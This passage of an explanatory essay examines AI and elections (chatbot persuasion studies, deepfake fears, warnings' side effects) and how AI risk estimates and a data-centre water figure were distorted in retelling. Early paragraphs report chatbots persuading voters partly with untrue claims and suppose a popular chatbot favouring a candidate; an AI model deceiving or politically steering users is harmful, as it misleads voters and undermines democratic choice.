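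In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were untrue. Before the experiments appeared, Simon and Altay had acknowledged that a chatbot can pick facts selectively, but they hoped that chatbots might be more persuasive when the truth was on their side. Hackenburg's results weaken that hope.

One warning was that AI would write a different message for every voter. Sceptics reply that targeted political advertising has small effects, that AI models know little about individual voters, and that AI does not make it cheaper to reach them. This reply has held up better than the sceptics' replies to other warnings. In a 2024 study summarised by Simon and Altay, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive, on average, than its general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that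 personalisation added little to persuasiveness compared with training and instructions.

The sceptics were therefore largely right about the ways people in 2023 feared AI would damage democracy, but they underestimated how persuasive a conversation with a chatbot can be. A chatbot that can answer a voter's objections for ten minutes is more persuasive than a leaflet, even if it knows nothing about the voter beforehand.

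### From an experiment to a vote count

Lin and colleagues tested this kind of conversation during real campaigns. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections in 2025. Each person talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for campaign advertisements. The one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted supporters of the opposing candidate by about ten points.

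These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but they were measured by what people told researchers after being paid to have a conversation. To change a vote count, a campaign must also persuade people to talk to its chatbot, and the effect must last until polling day and be large enough to change how they vote.

In a hypothetical election, two candidates have a million supporters each, and one has a chatbot that converts 4% of the opposing voters who talk to it. This is a generous assumption, because a four-point shift on a scale is not the same as 4% of people changing sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month, so we can assume the same share of converts stays converted. Each of them moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

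| | Few people use the chatbot | Half the voters use it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing voters who talk to it | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Change their minds (4%) | 800 | 20,000 |
| Still convinced on polling day (40%) | 320 | 8,000 |
| Change in the margin | 640 votes | 16,000 votes |
| As a share of all votes | 0.03 points | 0.8 points |

The first column is closer to what a campaign could achieve with its own chatbot, because few people want to argue with an opposing campaign's chatbot. The second shows why some people worry more about the companies behind the most popular chatbots. If one of these products favoured a candidate, by design or by accident, it would already have an audience. A change of 0.8 points would decide some national elections, though not most.

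Field experiments on ordinary campaigning suggest that even the first column may be too high. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, in which the average effect on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. Nine further experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and found only very small effects on turnout. Chatbots may do better than advertisements, as Lin and colleagues found, but these field experiments took place during real campaigns, when the other side was advertising too.

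### Harm from the warnings themselves

Exaggerated warnings can do damage too. Simon, Altay and Mercier feared that repeated alarms about AI would make people distrust accurate news. Simon and Altay support this concern with an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which showed that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. Telling them to trust even less could therefore make their judgement worse.

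In a 2024 US experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, people who read alarming accounts of disinformation saw it as a greater danger and were more willing to support restrictions on online speech. They also became less satisfied with the state of American democracy. A survey taken straight after reading cannot show how long such a change lasts, but people who follow the news read many such accounts.

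Politicians can exploit distrust through the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as an AI fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim won back more support than apologising or staying silent. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

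Politicians may find it easier to dismiss a real video as fake today, because the researchers ran their experiments before AI video became as convincing as it is now. The experiments also don't show that expert warnings created the advantage politicians gain from calling true reports fake, because the researchers varied what politicians said and not how many warnings people had heard. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that the tactic is older than generative AI. Donald Trump, for example, questioned whether the 2005 *Access Hollywood* recording of him was real.

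Suspicion of AI can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. During Britain's 2024 general election, people accused a candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, but he received online abuse. Stockwell blames persistent exaggeration of the AI threat for helping such conspiracy theories spread. According to DIGIT, the Turing Institute researchers thought that AI-generated threats and the hype about them were both eroding trust, but they did not conclude that everyone should stop issuing warnings.

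### A false alarm or a prevented harm?

Those who gave the warnings can reasonably reply that 2024 may have gone well because people listened. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the American election. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the person who used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. A fine that large may have deterred others.

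There is some evidence for deterrence. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit legal and reputational risks. This would help explain why Kapoor and Narayanan found so many harmless cases. But defamation law and the embarrassment of getting caught are much older than the warnings about AI, so the warnings deserve only part of the credit.

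If precautions prevented serious harm, places without them should have suffered more. Countries prepared for their elections very differently, yet Kapoor and Narayanan knew of none in which AI misinformation had as much impact as people had feared. Restrictions on AI also did not stop cheap fakes, which are made without AI and were far more common than deepfakes. If fake images and videos could easily swing a national election, cheap fakes should have done so.

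Records of failed attempts would help too. An AI company could publish how many requests for election fakes its models refused, and a social network could publish how many fake accounts it removed before they gained an audience. Large numbers would suggest that these measures prevented some harm, although they would not show how many votes were at stake. Researchers could also compare how often voters made mistakes in similar regions where a chatbot did and did not answer election questions.

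The specific fear that deepfakes would decide national elections in 2024 looks like a false alarm on the comparisons available so far, though they don't rule out that it was only premature. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar fears before the American election of 2020 and after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and mention a failed American bill of 1912 to criminalise some retouching of photographs. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss a warning about chatbots, which, unlike retouched photographs, can hold a conversation.

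Local elections are the most likely exception. Stockwell notes that voters may be more open-minded about the candidates, and that fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching. An effect too small to matter in an election with two million voters could also decide a council seat.

### Slower effects

Democracy can also weaken without anyone deceiving voters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would classify as authoritarian in its Democracy Index by 2040. Two of the ten, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

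If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of those eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

When the institute did not specify the pace of AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two. This forecast can't be compared directly with the 25% figure for rapid progress, because it is the number an expert considers most typical, while the 25% is the chance of an unusually bad outcome. A person could expect no change and still see a 15% chance that two more countries will turn authoritarian. To find out how much of the 25% is due to AI, we would need the chance of the same outcome if progress is slow.

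The forecast is also for 2040, and the panel has no record of accurate predictions that far ahead. Still, the quiet elections of 2024 are poor evidence against it, because the danger it describes comes from governments, not anonymous people making fake videos. Simon and Altay themselves consider state oppression, attacks on journalists and the intimidation of election officials more pressing threats than AI-generated content. A government could use AI for all three, for instance by identifying protesters from video or searching every journalist's messages for a source. The Democracy Index may reflect the resulting loss of freedom, but investigators would have to establish separately how much of it AI made possible.

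## How do estimates change in the retelling, and how could they be reported better?

The estimate of a 25% chance that at least two more of the world's largest economies will turn authoritarian assumes rapid progress in AI, a condition that a headline could easily omit. Most people see an estimate only after several others have shortened it. When Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) began with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe, without saying by when. Retellings of two surveys and a figure about water show how such details are lost and sometimes replaced by new mistakes.

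### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts' direct question in 2023 covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as human extinction. The survey's own paper first shortened this to extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She says there is some evidence it was a small part, since several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. Calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. If a researcher who answered 5% meant 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment, a headline about a 5% chance of extinction would give five times the researcher's estimate.

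Scientific American noted that nearly all the early January 2024 headlines about AI Impacts' survey were versions of the same claim, that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The first sentence of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* added that AI would "become uncontrollable" first. This combined the number from one survey question with the scenario from another. The 5% came from researchers who were asked a question that didn't mention control, while those asked about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%.

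Gizmodo also made a mistake in the other direction when it reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction "a non-zero possibility". 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the share who gave it a non-zero chance was probably larger.

Other outlets changed different details. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reported that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance", when they had said 5% or more, some of them much more. IFLScience quoted the full outcome, including disempowerment, but gave the mean as 5% when it was 16.2%. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was the most careful with the number. It kept "5% or greater", made clear that a majority had said so, and kept the condition that AI must first become smarter than people,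 but it still wrote of an "extinction-level event".

Leaving out disempowerment made the outcome sound worse, but leaving out "or more" and confusing the two averages made the number sound smaller. Because these errors didn't all make the estimates more alarming, haste explains them better than a wish to frighten readers does.

### Eighteen risks become one

The Delphi study's result passed through two university press offices in June 2026 before it reached the trade press. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level", a convenient line for comparing 24 risks. They add that the percentages summarise what experts believe, not how often such things happen, and that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across the line. Some risks were close to it, such as false information, which averaged 12.8% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%).

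MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) kept the definition of catastrophe and the warning against combining the risks into one figure. But one of its headings stated that catastrophic risks from AI "are far above standard tolerability thresholds", which presents the experts' beliefs as fact.

Two days later came University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). In it Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, said that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. Eighteen separate figures had become one. As a minimum this is defensible, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be smaller than the chance of the likeliest one. The same reasoning gives a higher minimum, though:

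P(at least one) ≥ P(dangerous capabilities) = 21.5%

If we treat the averages as one person's beliefs, the release understated what they imply. Even 21.5% is only an inference, because nobody asked the experts for an overall figure.

The release also changed the condition from "business as usual", which includes existing safeguards, to "if no action is taken". It left out the researchers' warnings that the panel had no record of accurate forecasting and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI's risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

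One sentence grew stronger almost every time someone repeated it. Saeri and colleagues wrote that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, "likely triggering" compulsory safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative dropped "likely" on its project page. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, wrote that mitigation "becomes legally required" at this level of risk, and named American regulators of dams and water infrastructure.

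In both releases Neil Thompson of MIT compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where people would not accept such risks. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. A loss of $100 billion over five years is an average of:

$100 billion / 5 = $20 billion a year

Some of the 24 risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who added up the losses over the whole period, and expected today's crime and fraud to double, could have called the total catastrophic. Regulators would refuse a reactor with a 10% chance of killing a million people, but we can infer little from that about how they should treat a doubling of fraud.

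Every version kept the definition of catastrophe, even IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which began with "a very real risk" of "an international catastrophe". But the retellings left out the information readers need to judge the number.

| Version | Warns against combining the risks | Mentions that the panel may be unusually worried | Gives margins of error |
|---|---|---|---|
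| Saeri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIT Sloan | Yes | No | No |
| University of Queensland | No | No | No |
| IDM | No | No | No |
| PPC Land | No | Yes | Calls them wide, without figures |

PPC Land exaggerated the legal consequences but was franker about the panel than either university. Still, it called the answers "calibrated expert beliefs". When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Nobody has tested these experts this way, and Saeri and colleagues themselves suspect that forecasters would do better.

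### A thousand times too much water

The journalist Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* (2025) includes a chapter on a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 or so residents. She had divided the most that Google might draw, 169 litres a second, by the residents' consumption in 2019:

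5,329,584,000 litres / 5,097,946 litres ≈ 1,045

Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that the second figure was impossible. Over a year, it would give each resident about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water, for drinking, cooking and washing. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (November 2025), he suggested that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

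Masley was right. Hao (2025) explains in a correction on her website that the Chilean government document she relied on had the wrong unit. She accepted responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense, thanked Masley, and sent her publisher a new sentence in which the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. By the corrected figures, it could use 1.045 times as much.

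Masley had claimed a larger error, a factor of 4,500. A factor of about 1,000 comes from the unit error, which everyone agrees on. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from his estimate that the building would normally use only about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as a Google site in Oregon does. Hao declined to apply this discount because there is no scientific agreement on its size and companies sometimes ask for more water later. She notes that Amazon asked a regional government in Spain for 48% more water at three existing sites.

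Even with the right unit, the same building can sound enormous or minor:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum use against residents of Cerrillos, with the wrong unit | 1,045 times |
| Maximum use against residents of Cerrillos, corrected | 1.05 times |
| Maximum use against the water system that serves Cerrillos and its neighbours, about 650,000 people | 10% |
| Masley's estimate of normal use against the same system | 3% |

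Each of the last three rows is a fair description if the writer explains what it compares. A reader who sees only "more than a whole town" will get a very different idea of the project from one who sees only "3%".

Masley's criticism also contained mistakes. He wrote that the data centre "is using" water, but Hao had written "could use", and Google never built the data centre. He also miscalculated 3.8 million litres a day as 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion, though his 3% figure is about right either way.

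Hao also corrected a global projection. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but the researchers she cited had projected that AI would withdraw that much. Withdrawn water includes what power stations take from a river and return to it, while consumed water evaporates or otherwise doesn't come back. The researchers projected that 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters would be consumed, out of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters (1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons) withdrawn, so the original wording overstated consumption about elevenfold.

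Nobody appears to have counted how many people saw the claim and how many saw the correction. Copies already sold still contain the old sentence, and Masley found that Hao had repeated the thousandfold comparison in an interview. But Hao announced the correction on social media, and *Wired* covered it in an article that Undark (2025) republished.

The correction then became distorted too. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment advertised a podcast in which Bateman and Masley (2026) would discuss "why a bestselling book overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The thousandfold error concerned only one planned building in Chile, but someone who read only the advertisement might think every figure about AI's water use was a thousand times too high.

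The experts quoted in Undark's article would object to that. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, sees no national water crisis in the near term but expects big problems where water is already scarce. One such place is Chile, which has had a drought for about fifteen years. The industry simplifies too. A lobby group called data centres' water use "minimal", and Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. He didn't define an average query or say whether he had counted the water needed to train the model.

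### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

One remedy is to print a range instead of a single number. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants who saw a figure, for example for unemployment, with a numerical range thought it less certain than those who saw the figure alone. They trusted the number and its source only slightly less, although journalists and officials often fear that giving a range will make people trust them less. Vague verbal warnings, such as a remark that the true number could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

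This is encouraging, but statisticians can measure unemployment to within a few percent. The superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight, and nobody will be able to check them against a later count. Readers might react worse to a range that wide, and, as Dieckmann's experiments suggest, they may settle on whichever end suits them.

A range can also describe either the uncertainty in a panel's average or the spread of its members' answers. The Delphi study's interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the researchers know the panel's average. The experts' individual answers differ by much more. If the researchers had recruited four times as many similar experts, the interval would have roughly halved while the disagreement stayed the same. The AI Impacts researchers warn that the interval around their combined forecast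 for high-level machine intelligence narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people had answered, not because they had come to agree.

A newspaper that prints "17% to 26%" without explaining this would therefore make the experts look far more united than they are.

### Likely, very likely

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, took a different approach and fixed the meaning of its words. The main terms are:

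- virtually certain: 99–100%
- very likely: 90–100%
- likely: 66–100%
- about as likely as not: 33–66%
- unlikely: 0–33%
- very unlikely: 0–10%
- exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understand these terms, first in the United States and then, in a study published in 2014, in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. When the researchers printed the numbers next to the words in each sentence, people's interpretations came closer to the official meanings, though many still didn't match.

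The scale has a worse defect for AI, where even small probabilities matter. A 5% chance of extinction is "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to stop worrying, although few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% and one in a million, and much of the argument about extinction is over which of those is closer to the truth.

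AI researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary for probabilities. AI Impacts defined "unlikely" as 10–40% in one survey question, so a 36% chance is "unlikely" there but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. A common scale would remove that confusion only if writers kept the numbers beside the words, and the numbers would then convey most of the information.

### Showing who disagrees

Reporting how the answers were distributed avoids some of these problems. The abstract of AI Impacts' survey paper, for example, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Readers can tell from this that many researchers are seriously worried and many are not, which neither the median nor the mean can show.

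Journalists more often show disagreement by quoting one expert from each side. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse than the others at telling questions on which the panel nearly agreed from questions on which it was divided, even though they had the exact numbers too. A debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun could have the same effect, because both their estimates are far from what most researchers say.

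The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 British summit, has to describe this disagreement to ministers. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. The report gives no joint estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI and describes experts' positions in words. Some consider such an event implausible, others consider it likely, and others think it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The report makes no policy recommendations, so contributors who want different laws can still agree on a summary of the evidence.

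A report that lists the minority's view can show dangers that a forced consensus would leave out. In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the climate panel for concentrating on what its authors could agree about. The range the panel published that year for future sea-level rise left out faster ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to quantify it. Policymakers could easily have mistaken the top of that range for the worst case.

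But "some experts" could mean two contributors or fifty. A minister who reads that some consider a loss of control likely and some consider it implausible may picture an even split, much as Koehler's participants did. Contributors could answer an anonymous poll, as the Delphi experts did, and the report could print the distribution of answers next to the text. Critics of expert probabilities, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would presumably object that this makes guesses look official, but readers could at least see whether the field was divided or only a few experts dissented.

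### Keeping the condition

Conditional forecasts separate two questions that a single number runs together. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reader can combine these with her own view of the pace. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities and she thought rapid progress 25% likely, she would arrive at:

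0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If she thought it 75% likely, the answer would be 8%. The two readers can then see that they agree about how dangerous fast AI improvement would be and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people remember the condition a week later. The Queensland release changed a condition within days of the paper's publication, and the institute itself misreported a forecast when it made its 23% error. Putting the condition first may help, because an editor who trims the end of a sentence will then leave it in. The condition is harder to cut from "If AI progresses rapidly, the typical expert sees a 10% chance ..." than from "Experts see a 10% chance ... if AI progresses rapidly".

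### One headline rewritten

Gizmodo reported in a headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. The headline leaves out one of the two outcomes the question covered, the time period and the disagreement among researchers. The version of AI Impacts' question with a 100-year limit is the best basis for a better headline because it specifies the period.

The survey's figures also show how far the answers to it differed. The gap between the bottom quarter of the answers and the top quarter was 19.9 percentage points. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, the top quarter must have begun at 19.9% or higher. A headline has little room, but "AI researchers split over risk of catastrophe within 100 years" would fit, and the first sentence could supply the rest:

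In October 2023, 655 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Half of them put it at 5% or less, and a quarter put it at about 20% or more.
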